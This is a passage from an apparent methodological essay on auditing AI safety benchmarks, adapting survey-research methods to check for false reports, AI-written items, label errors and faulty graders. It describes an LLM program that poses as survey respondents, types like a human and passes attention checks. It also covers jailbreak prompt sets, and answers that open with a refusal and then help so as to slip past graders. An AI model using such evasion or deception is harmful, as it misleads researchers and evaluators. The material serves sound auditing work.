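A nonrandom sample can also be right for comparisons. Brecher and Brecher argue that critics misjudged Kinsey by treating his work as an opinion poll. They accept that his sample could not reliably show what proportion of people did something. But many of his findings were about links, such as the one between late puberty in boys and less frequent sex in later life. To test these, they write, researchers should seek out groups that are as different as possible and see whether the link appears in all of them. A random sample might include too few people from some groups,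 such as widowers, to tell.

An auditor can use the same method to test whether a model refuses polite requests for lies less often than blunt ones. The set should include many kinds of lie and many kinds of user, with a polite and a blunt version of each request. It doesn't matter if real users are seldom polite. If the difference in refusal rates appears with flatmates, employers and choirmasters, it is probably real.

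But selection can also create false links, a risk that Brecher and Brecher take too lightly. They write that volunteering does no harm as long as both groups volunteered under the same conditions. Suppose a benchmark accepts only items that are long or contain slang. All the short items will then contain slang, while many of the long ones won't. Length and slang will therefore seem connected even if they are unrelated in real requests, and even though every item was admitted under the same rule.

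Brecher and Brecher allow one exception to their advice against publishing proportions. They think researchers may publish an estimate from a flawed sample when there is a real need for it, provided they state the sample's shortcomings. Kinsey's figures on homosexuality came from such a sample, but it was by far the best anyone had, and the alternative was ignorance and myth. A company facing a new kind of misuse may be in the same position. It can publish a failure rate from 80 hastily collected items if it explains how it collected them.

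Rare requests are the hardest to represent in a sample. Yu and colleagues used figures that put self-harm at about 0.05% of real queries, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain around five. The solution is to sample rare requests at a higher rate, choose at random within each group, and record the chances of selection.

Suppose a company has logged 100,000 requests and a filter has flagged 500 of them as risky. The testers draw 250 at random from the flagged requests and 250 from the rest. The model fails on 50 of the flagged requests and one of the others. The unweighted failure rate is 51 out of 500, or 10.2%, which reflects the testers' choice to take half of the items from each group. Weighting each group by its share of the log corrects this. A failure rate of 20% on the 500 flagged requests means 100 failures, and a rate of 0.4% on the other 99,500 means 398, so the overall rate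 is about 0.5%.

The estimate is weak because four fifths of the estimated failures are among requests that the filter did not flag, and the evidence for those failures is a single item. With one failure in 250, the true rate in that group could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.2%, so the overall rate could be from about 0.1% to 2.3%. If the testers can test another 1,000 items, they should take most of them from the unflagged requests.

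## Checking whether people told the truth

Laumann's random sample avoided the volunteers who may have distorted Kinsey's figures, but it still relied on people's word. People can misreport by hiding things they did or claiming things they never did. Benchmark contributors can also misreport, for instance by falsely saying that an incident happened or that they wrote a text themselves.

### Why people hide and invent

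Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, call a question sensitive if a truthful answer could bring disapproval or punishment, or if the question itself seems to invade privacy. They cite a comparison of a large US survey with abortion clinic records, which suggested that the women surveyed had reported fewer than half of their abortions.

Other people invent answers because they want to boast, please the interviewer, have fun or get paid for finishing. Richard Lewontin, a biologist who reviewed Laumann's study for The New York Review of Books in 1995, noticed that men reported about 75% more partners over five years than women. If same-sex partners are excluded, the two averages should be about equal, because each new pairing adds one partner to the men's total and one to the women's. Laumann's team listed seven possible explanations, including sex abroad, but suspected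 that most of the gap came from men exaggerating or women understating.

Lewontin thought this made it futile to take the study's other results seriously. That seems too harsh, since someone can inflate a count and still answer other questions honestly. But his check is useful because it needs no outside record. If two totals have to match and don't, some of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell whose.

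### Kinsey's questions

Kinsey expected people to hide things. In PBS's *Questions About Sex*, Pat Sheffield recalls that her interviewer, Wardell Pomeroy, never asked whether she had done something, only how often she did it. Laumann says there that this wording requires people to deny a behaviour rather than confess to it, and calls the change one of Kinsey's big scientific legacies.

A question that assumes someone has done something makes it easier to admit and harder to deny. Sheffield, who had never been kissed, told Pomeroy so. Someone more anxious to please might have made up a number. Lewontin tells of a researcher in colonial Uganda whose assistants said yes to whatever he asked. He planned to ask each question twice, worded so that the right answer would be "yes" once and "no" once. This would have exposed anyone who always agreed, but he still wouldn't have known what they had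 done.

Kinsey could catch careless answers by repeating questions and re-interviewing people. But consistent answers are weak evidence of honesty, because a man with a reason to lie in one interview probably had the same reason years later.

### Letting people answer in private

Tourangeau and Smith tested whether people admit more when they don't have to tell an interviewer. In 1994 they sent interviewers with laptops to a random sample of adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For one group, the interviewer read out the questions and typed the answers. A second group read the questions on the screen and typed their own answers, and a third did the same while a recording played the questions through earphones.

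Among people questioned by an interviewer, 44.8% said they had used marijuana. The figure was 58.0% for those who read the questions themselves and 66.3% for those who also heard them. The figures for cocaine were 11.3%, 11.4% and 20.4%, but the cocaine differences could be due to chance.

More admissions don't necessarily mean more honesty, since nobody knew how many of these people had really used marijuana. The answers about sexual partners are better evidence, because men's and women's totals should match. Privacy tended to bring those totals closer together. Women reported more partners when they typed their own answers, while men who read the questions on the screen reported 10% to 46% fewer than men who faced an interviewer, depending on the period. The evidence is not strong, because only 57% of the people selected took part, and the gap clearly narrowed only among those who had first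 answered questions expressing strict views about sex.

### Hiding the individual answer

Some methods protect people by preventing even the researcher from knowing what a person's answer means. In a list experiment, half the people see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have eaten a colleague's lunch from the office fridge." If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.0, about 10% have eaten a colleague's lunch. The estimate is imprecise because people also differ in how many of the harmless statements are true of them. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

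Stanley Warner proposed the other main method, randomized response, in 1965. Each person spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "I have eaten a colleague's lunch", and otherwise on "I have never eaten a colleague's lunch". The person says only "true" or "false".

Let π be the share of people who have eaten a colleague's lunch. They say "true" if the pointer lands on the first statement, and everyone else says "true" if it lands on the second. The expected share of "true" answers, λ (lambda), is therefore

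λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The standard error of λ from n people is √(λ(1 − λ)/n). Dividing it by 2p − 1 gives the standard error of π.

Suppose p is 0.7 and 340 of 1,000 people say "true". If nobody had ever eaten a colleague's lunch, about 300 would still have said "true" because the pointer landed on the second statement. The estimated share who have eaten a colleague's lunch is therefore (0.34 − 0.30)/0.4, or 10%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If everyone had answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would have been only 0.9 points. Warner's method needs almost 16 times as many people to be equally precise.

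That is only worth accepting if many people would lie when asked directly. If a quarter of the lunch thieves denied it, the direct question would give about 7.5%, which is usually closer to the truth than Warner's method would get with 1,000 people. If half of them denied it, Warner's method would usually do better.

The protection isn't complete either. Someone who says "true" has a 21% chance of being a thief, compared with 10% for people in general. A p closer to 0.5 would protect people better but make the estimate even less precise. At exactly 0.5, thieves and non-thieves are equally likely to say "true", so the answers can't be used to estimate how many people are thieves.

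### Do these methods produce the truth?

According to *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017), a widely cited 2005 meta-analysis concluded that randomized response gives more valid data. But most such evaluations assume that a method producing more admissions is more accurate, which makes sense only if nobody falsely admits anything.

Höglinger and Diekmann tested this assumption on a popular variant called the crosswise model. People get two questions at once, a sensitive one and a harmless one such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They say only whether their two answers are the same. The calculation is the same as Warner's, with birthdays in place of the pointer.

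The 1,685 participants belonged to a German online panel. Two questions were about things that almost nobody in the panel could have experienced: receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, an infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported receiving an organ and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model's estimates were 8% and 5%. Its estimate for excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the figure from direct questions, which earlier researchers would probably have taken as a sign of honesty.

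Even a comparison with the correct total can miss such errors. Höglinger and Diekmann also asked people whether they had passed the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam, which the researchers already knew from an earlier survey. The method wrongly classified about 7% of those who had not passed as having passed, but errors in the other direction almost cancelled these out, so the overall estimate looked right.

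Careless answers are part of the problem. *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* notes that random answers pull crosswise estimates towards 50%. If 16% of people answered at random, the estimate would be that 8% had a donated organ even if nobody did. Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause, though some badly chosen harmless questions and people rushing through the instructions probably contributed. Wolter and Diekmann later looked for false admissions in list experiments too, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*.

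### Why a few false claims ruin a rare figure

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people do something, and that 2% of the others falsely say they do. The survey gets 100 true "yes" answers and 198 false ones. About two thirds of the "yes" answers are false, and the estimate is about 3%, three times the real figure.

False denials would do much less damage here. If half of the 100 hid the behaviour, the survey would miss only 50 people. For a common behaviour, false denials would do more damage than false claims. If 3,000 people (30%) do something and 2% of the other 7,000 falsely claim to, the survey would count 140 people too many. If half of the 3,000 hid it, the survey would miss 1,500.

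The same arithmetic applies to medical tests for rare diseases. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such tests:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait who appear to have it, and the false-negative rate is the share of people with the trait who appear not to have it. In the example, (2.98% − 2%) / 0.98 gives the correct 1%.

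The correction is only as accurate as the error rates put into it. When a behaviour is rare, even a small mistake about how often people falsely claim it can greatly distort the estimate. If researchers assumed a false-positive rate of 1%, their estimate would double to 2%, and if they assumed 3%, it would fall slightly below zero. Warner's estimator is a special case of this formula, in which the pointer sets both error rates at 1 − p. Careless answers distort the estimate so much because they change error rates that the formula treats as known.

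### Teenagers with artificial limbs

Add Health, a long-running study of American adolescents, began in the 1990s with a questionnaire that tens of thousands of pupils filled in at school. Interviewers later visited some of them at home and also spoke to a parent. Xitao Fan and colleagues compared the answers given at school and at home. Many pupils who had said at school that they were adopted had not been, and nearly all of those who had claimed an artificial limb did not have one.

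The jokers also gave unusual answers to other questions, so adopted children in the school data seemed to differ more from their classmates than they really did. The jokers had answered in private, as Tourangeau and Smith's results support. Privacy encourages people with something to hide to answer truthfully, but it also means that nobody is there to question a false claim about having an artificial leg.

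Ritch Savin-Williams and Kara Joyner later suggested that jokers might partly explain why many boys who reported same-sex attraction in the study's first wave described themselves as heterosexual when they were older. Other researchers disagreed, because young people also change how they see themselves or go back to hiding their attraction. Asking about artificial limbs is a much better test of honesty, because someone who has one will still have it a few months later.

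### Licensed to operate a submarine

In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the result as almost certainly wrong. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up online and often get paid for each survey.

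Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (March 2024) uses the poll as an example of what can go wrong on such panels. In its own opt-in survey, Pew asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Pew notes that the real share rounds to zero. In another study, young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were also more likely than others to answer "yes" to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions.

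Many of these "Hispanic" respondents may not have been Hispanic, because people who say yes to every question also say yes to belonging to a minority. If a sample of 1,000 contains 100 Hispanic people and 50 others who tick every box, those 50 make up a third of the people recorded as Hispanic but only 5% of the whole sample.

Removing bogus respondents is harder than spotting them. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods. Removing these respondents generally improved the data, but no method did so reliably. Matching people to official voter files increased the error because it removed too many genuine respondents.

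### Surveys that never took place

Sometimes a researcher invents the answers. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student in Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made people more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the effect lasted for months.

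David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and began a similar one in 2015. Far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported, so Broockman and Kalla contacted the firm they believed had done his survey, which had no record of the project. With Peter Aronow, they found that the first round of LaCour's answers closely matched an older national survey. The later rounds looked like the first with small random changes added, without the odd jumps found in real people's answers. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015, though LaCour denied inventing the data.

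Asking respondents the same question twice would not have exposed this, because the respondents may not have existed. The reviewers at *Science* had no obvious reason to suspect anything. Broockman and Kalla found out because they tried to run the study themselves and then looked at the raw data.

*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, that was also caught through its raw data. The firm first appeared in June 2026, and major poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*, used its figures. On 15 October it shared raw data with another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, which investigated and asked for comment. Five days later Wedgewood admitted making up its data.

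### Answers written by AI

Inventing respondents who give consistent answers no longer takes much skill. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to fill in online surveys. A prompt of about 500 words gives it an invented person to play, such as an 88-year-old grandmother, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers. It types one key at a time and makes plausible typing errors.

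The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. But it named about three quarters of the US state capitals, which is more than most people could.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that filling in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that watches its members for months. They also distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, people who have a program do the whole survey, and programs that operate on a platform without anyone's help. Westwood did not publish the program's code, so nobody else can test it. These are fair points, though one co-author works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants,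 and another used to advise it.

Three later studies looked for AI-written answers on the platforms themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting in a summer 2025 survey about drones. A preprint funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, used Prolific's own detection tool on about 4,800 answers from 12 companies and 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave twelve tests to participants from seven platforms and kept the five tests that worked best.

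| Study | What counted as suspicious | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitting to AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | A flag from Prolific's own tool | Under 1% (12 companies together) | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 6% | 41% |

The percentages differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. Xu and Malkin's method also catches people who have a chatbot edit their own words, while Zhang and colleagues mainly looked for programs that fill in the whole survey. The preprint's lead author works for Prolific and also signed the reply to Westwood, so the two reassuring publications are not independent. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the tool. Still, all three studies found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere.

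Zhang and colleagues gave the same tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% of them failed. If the tests caught every program, correcting for that false-positive rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula would reduce Prolific's 6% to about 4%. Even 4% may be too high, because people at home may paste text or look things up for innocent reasons. The in-person results also showed that some tests were bad, because more than 16% of these verified humans failed them.

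The best single test looked at how respondents typed. Other tests used instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read, or questions that people usually get wrong and models get right. One program, built by someone who knew the tests and could practise on them, went undetected in every test it attempted. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Nobody would use it to make money at that price, though someone who wanted to distort a poll might, and cheaper models could make it profitable.

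Text alone reveals much less. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors can identify answers written entirely by a model but perform close to chance on surveys completed by AI agents. A better method raised the average score on these surveys from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Plenty of survey fraud doesn't involve AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers in Facebook posts, and people abroad with little English answering surveys for a living. Fraud can also come suddenly when a survey is open to anyone. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about feet that received 32 answers in its first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, most of them apparently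 written by AI.

### Contributors who are paid per success

Survey checks were mostly designed to catch people who hide things. Benchmark contributors more often have a reason to make things up, so auditors have to reverse some of the checks.

Suppose a company pays £5 for every prompt that makes its model fail. A contributor might send the same trick in twenty versions, present a lucky failure as a reliable one, or edit the model's answer before submitting it. Testers can send the prompt to the same version of the model again, which gives an auditor a great advantage over a survey researcher, who can't replay a respondent's past.

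One failed attempt to repeat the result proves little, since models vary their answers. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 12% chance of never working in 20 tries. For a prompt that works half the time, the chance is about one in a million. The auditor should therefore ask contributors how often each prompt worked and look for people whose claims regularly fail to hold up. Ideally, the company's own software sends the prompts and stores the answers, so nobody has to rely on the contributor's account. Lewontin's method of comparing totals that should match can also help. If contributors claim 400 failures and the server recorded 310, the difference of 90 needs to be explained.

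A flat fee gives people no reason to fake a failure, but it does give them a reason to rush, as on the survey platforms. Paying them only after their result has been successfully repeated seems safer.

### Invented incidents

A repeat can't show whether an incident, such as the dispute over the wind chimes, happened. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that an AI agent can discuss a shampoo fluently but "has never used it". A model can describe a quarrel between neighbours just as fluently without having witnessed one.

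Kinsey's wording, "When did this happen to you?", would make matters worse here because it practically invites a contributor to supply a date. The auditor should instead ask whether the story is true, adapted or made up, and the company should pay the same for each so that contributors lose nothing by being honest. It also helps if the answer goes to the auditor and not to the supplier who decides on the next contract.

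A version of Pew's submarine question would be easy to add. The submission form could ask which chatbot was involved and list one that doesn't exist among the options. Anyone who ticks it is careless or lying, so the auditor can look closely at their other items. A careful liar will avoid the fake option, and the question stops working once contributors hear about it.

Asking contributors for details again a month later can catch people who invented a story and kept no notes, but honest people forget things too. An outside record, such as the original chat in the user's account or a complaint to the council, is much better evidence. Checking a random sample of claimed incidents against such records would let the auditor estimate how many are false. If contributors report a rare kind of incident, the auditor should check every report, because even a few invented ones could outnumber the real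 cases.

### Text written by a model

Asking contributors whether they used a model is easy, but only an admission is informative. In Xu and Malkin's study, all 150 participants on Prolific denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Asking people beforehand not to use it may help a little. When the survey included this request, the share of Prolific participants who looked suspicious fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many nonsensical answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data.

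The typing test that worked well for Zhang and colleagues doesn't carry over directly. People who write items to make a chatbot fail have to try them on a chatbot, so they routinely switch windows and paste text. A company could have them write each item in a box that records their typing and test it on the chatbot only afterwards. For existing items, the auditor has a typing record only if somebody kept one.

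That leaves detectors that judge the text, which are poor at short passages, and most benchmark items are short. They may still help estimate what share of the items models wrote. Suppose a detector flags 10% of items known to be written by people and 60% of items known to be written by models, and then flags 12% of a supplier's 1,000 items. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (12% − 10%) / (60% − 10%), or 4%, so models wrote about 40 of the items. The detector would have flagged about 24 of those 40, along with about 96 items written by people, so an auditor who accused the writers of all 120 flagged items would be wrong about four times out of five.

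The two error rates apply only if the known examples resemble the supplier's items in length, topic and language. If the detector actually flags 12% of human writing of this kind, the estimate falls to zero.

With randomized response, writers could reveal how common cheating is without incriminating themselves. But with 30 writers and p at 0.7, an estimate of 10% would have a standard error of about 22 points. Even with thousands of writers, the auditor would learn how many had used a model but not which items to remove. List experiments can't identify those items either. Either method might help the organisers of a very large public contest find out whether their rules are working.

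For a supplier with 30 writers, contacting the people who supposedly did the work, as Broockman and Kalla did, makes more sense. The auditor can pick five writers at random from the payment records, speak to them without the supplier present, and ask each to show drafts and explain how they came up with a few of their items. If the supplier generated everything itself, it will have trouble producing the writers. If the writers exist but used a chatbot, talking to them alone won't reveal it, and the auditor will have to rely on the drafts.

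## Checking labels and automatic graders

An item can have the wrong label even if its author was honest and its set of drafts is complete. The grader can also incorrectly score the model's answer to a good item. An auditor can check both labels and grades by asking people to judge a sample of each again.

### Labelling a sample again

The first step is to write down the rule. "Harmful" is too vague, so the rule for the petty-deceit benchmark might be that an item is harmful if its text shows that the user wants to deceive someone who could lose money, goods or reputation as a result. The note about the cake is harmful under this rule, and the excuse for missing choir practice is not. Some people will find that absurd, but they can say which part of the rule they would change.

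Benchmark creators don't always define their labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Models sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The benchmark's creators never defined these categories, so Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages from each and wrote their own criteria. Some criteria were simply choices, such as assigning all cheques to "budget" because they were more common there than under "invoice".

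With 200 items, it is easiest to check them all. In a larger set, the auditor should draw items at random within groups, for instance by supplier, subject and existing label, because errors can be concentrated in a few groups. In RVL-CDIP, 31% of the pages labelled "letter" had a wrong or doubtful label, compared with 1.5% of the résumés. A sample is usually good enough to estimate the overall rate. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages put it at 9.8%, and seven students who spent about two years reading everything found a rate of 10.5% in the same part of the benchmark.

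At least two people should then label the sample separately, without seeing the old labels. An audit of *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on AI agents, suggests why this matters. Models wrote its 1,000 records of agents at work, following plans that fixed in advance whether the agent would behave safely. Two members of the benchmark's team checked each record together with its labels, and a third settled disputes. They changed the safe/unsafe label on only five records, but they made 165 corrections to finer labels on 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records. The finer labels describe where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed.

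The reviewers kept about 87% of the labels for what the agent did wrong. But when three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch, their choice of failure type matched the corrected label only 67% of the time. There were 14 types, some very similar, and a reviewer who sees a plausible label will often accept it. The reviewers may also have accepted safe/unsafe labels too readily, but the students' test can't be used to check this because it included only unsafe records.

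### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Bill, label 100 items from the petty-deceit benchmark:

| | Bill: harmful | Bill: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: harmful | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ann: harmless | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 85 items, but they would have agreed on many of these by luck. If Ann had called 70% of the items harmful at random and Bill 65%, both would have said "harmful" for 0.70 × 0.65, or 45.5%, and both "harmless" for 0.30 × 0.35, or 10.5%. That makes 56% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

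kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.66. Fleiss's kappa does the same job for three or more people.

Kappa can be low even when people agree on most items. If Ann and Bill had both said "harmful" for 82 items and "harmless" for only 3, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85%. But chance agreement would have been 81% and kappa only 0.21, and they would have shown very little ability to recognise a harmless item.

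This happens with real labels too. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people judge models' answers to nine sets of prompts. In one set, called DAN, the three agreed unanimously on 92% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.53. In another, AutoDAN, they were unanimous on 83%, and kappa was 0.77. The published totals imply that only four answers in the DAN set were harmful, so nearly all the agreement there was about harmless ones. (The detailed results for the DAN set are probably a copying mistake, since all 23 graders have exactly the same scores on it as on AutoDAN.)

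An auditor should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. Neither can show that the labels are right, because two people who misunderstand the rule in the same way will agree perfectly.

### Mistakes and real disagreements

Once the reviewers have finished, they should explain each disputed label by citing the rule. This will settle some disputes. For example, Bill may have overlooked the word "don't", or Ann may have thought the jam in the glowing review was someone else's.

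The rule for settling the remaining disputes affects the error rate. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of spotting a wrong label, independently of the others. A majority vote will correct about 90% of the wrong labels, but a rule that all three must agree will correct only about 51%. Requiring unanimity protects correct labels from hasty changes but leaves many wrong ones in place.

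Some disagreements will remain after any amount of explanation because people have different ideas of what is harmful. Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google published the DICES dataset in 2023 to show these differences. They asked dozens of people to rate the safety of each chatbot conversation, recorded details such as the raters' age and gender, and kept every individual rating. Researchers can therefore check whether opinion on a conversation differs between groups, which a single majority label would hide.

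Suppose 40 people judge the request for a glowing review of one's own jam stall, and 24 call it harmful. If most of the other 16 have run a stall themselves, they probably understood the request and think everyone does this. If 39 had called it harmful, the one dissenter might just have pressed the wrong key. With the 24 to 16 split, a benchmark creator who asked only three of the 40 would have had about a 65% chance of getting a majority for "harmful" and a 35% chance of the opposite, so the label would depend largely on which three they asked.

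More reviewers won't remove this kind of disagreement, but they will give a better estimate of how opinion is split. The auditor can record the split next to the label and calculate the failure rate with and without the contested items. If five of the 14 failures on the 200 petty-deceit items are on requests that many people think are harmless, the auditor should tell readers.

### Letting a model choose what to check

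Reading thousands of items is slow and often unpleasant, so some auditors use a model to find suspicious labels. Suleymanov and colleagues did this with CourtGuard, a grader in which one language model writes the case that an answer breaks a written policy, a second writes the defense and a third produces the verdict. Where the verdict differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the item, and they changed the label only if all three accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in a sample from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in one from ToxicChat.

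Nobody reviewed the labels that CourtGuard agreed with, so any mistakes it shared with the original annotators remain in the data, and these figures can't be read as error rates. Each change also turned one of CourtGuard's apparent errors into a correct answer. On BeaverTails, the CourtGuard version with the best average score rose from 75% accuracy to 89%, a gain about as large as the share of labels changed. WildGuard, which had been ahead of it at 80%, also rose to 89%.

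Many of the changed labels may not have been mistakes. Suleymanov and colleagues applied one policy to benchmarks that had used different rules, and write that the changes often reflect this. BeaverTails labels depend on whether an answer removes the risk in a request, and its annotators agreed on only about 82% of the safe/unsafe labels. ToxicChat's labels can reflect what the user wrote, and some of its items contain no answer from the chatbot. Such an item may be correctly labelled toxic in ToxicChat but count as safe for someone who judges only answers.

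The corrections are also open to dispute. The reviewers changed the label on one answer to "unsafe", but in the published excerpt the model advises the user to contact the police, the vehicle licensing office and local scrapyards. An auditor should therefore count labels that break the benchmark's own rule separately from labels that break only the auditor's rule.

An audit that reviews only the labels a model disputes can also check a random sample of the others with little extra work. Suppose a model disputes 150 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels, and reviewers find that 60 of the 150 are wrong. They then check 100 of the other 850 at random and find three more errors. That suggests about 26 errors among the 850, so the estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is 8.6%, compared with 6% from the disputed labels alone. This estimate is imprecise because the random sample was small, and the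 true rate could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 13%.

Models may be more useful for finding contradictions between the parts of a benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which prompts a model to find conflicts between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software settings. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of human review, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring program searched for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

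A second test used 50 biology tasks, 17 of which experts had independently revised. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate problems. Five models together identified 20 of them, and the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, many of them overlapping. Of the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions, 24 looked like strong candidates for real defects, and these described five distinct problems. A person sorted through the findings in less than an hour.

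Neither benchmark tests for harmful content, but the method should also work on benchmarks that do, if their parts can contradict one another. If the rule for petty deceit exempts harmless excuses but the grader's instructions count every lie as a failure, a model could well detect the contradiction, but people would have to decide whether the exemption is a good idea. Models may also refuse to read harmful material. CourtGuard repeatedly instructs its models not to refuse.

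### Errors that all run one way

Other programs estimate the number of wrong labels without anyone reading the items. The usual method, confident learning, trains a model on some of the benchmark's labeled items, then flags any of the remaining items where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

Larson and Leach compared this method with their human review on RVL-CDIP's 40,000 test pages. For 11.8% of the pages, the reviewers either found the label wrong or could not decide. The program's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0% across eleven models, and it flagged at most 23% of the labels that the reviewers had marked. The most accurate of the eleven models gave the lowest estimate.

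The human figure isn't exact either. The reviewers could see the existing labels, and when several of them judged the same 1,500 pages, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74. But disagreement of that size could hardly explain why the program missed more than three quarters of the problems.

A better explanation is that the wrong labels follow a pattern. The reviewers relabelled 3,878 "letters", of which 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to label similar memos the same way. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so the program doesn't flag them. A more accurate model has learned the benchmark's patterns better, including its consistent errors.

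The clearest example is a page that contains only a notice that the image is not available online. It appears 54 times among the test pages and belongs in none of the 16 categories, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy as an advertisement. A program that used these classifiers to find label errors could flag only the 11 copies labeled something else, and it would suggest changing those to "advertisement" too.

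The notebooks behind Kinsey's tables would pass this kind of test for the same reason. If King misread children's reactions in the same direction every time, no entry would stand out, and a program trained on his notebooks would report very few errors. Such programs are good at finding slips, such as a résumé accidentally filed under invoices. To find a consistent error, the auditor needs a judgement from a person or program that hasn't learned from the same labels.

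Labels for harmful content may well contain errors like this. Suppose the people who built the petty-deceit benchmark labelled every request that mentions a flatmate as "deception", even a request for a thank-you note. A model trained on those labels would reproduce them, including the wrong ones. Golchin and Wetter, who counted the duplicates in AdvBench, also found that widely used sets of harmful prompts rely heavily on openly suspicious wording, so someone who reacted only to certain words could seem to label them well.

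### Checking the grader

A wrong label affects one item, while a faulty grader can affect how every answer is scored. In 2024, Souly and colleagues, who created StrongREJECT, found that many automatic graders exaggerated how well attacks on models worked. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was too vague or muddled to be useful. For example, a model might respond to the request about the cake with "Dear flatmate, regarding the cake, please consider the cake," which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

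Souly and colleagues built a grader that scores refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are. They also found that attacks that got past a model's refusals often made its answers worse, so graders that ignored quality overrated those attacks.

CourtGuard takes the opposite shortcut. To save money, it passes any answer that contains a standard refusal phrase without examining it further. But Suleymanov and colleagues themselves warn that some answers open with a refusal and then give the help anyway. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with deceiving your flatmate. Such a note would normally say that the cake has gone mouldy" might pass because of its first sentence. An auditor can write a few dozen test answers, some that are useless and some that refuse before helping, and check how the grader labels them.

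These trick answers reveal the grader's weaknesses but not how often those weaknesses cause errors in practice. To find out, people have to judge a random sample of the model's real answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The auditor can then calculate what share of the harmful answers the grader caught and what share of the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

Suleymanov and colleagues published such a comparison for 850 answers. At least two of three annotators judged 345 of them harmful. The next table has the results for four of the better graders. The last column shows the calculated failure rate each grader would give a model if 2% of the model's answers were really harmful and the grader's error rates stayed the same.

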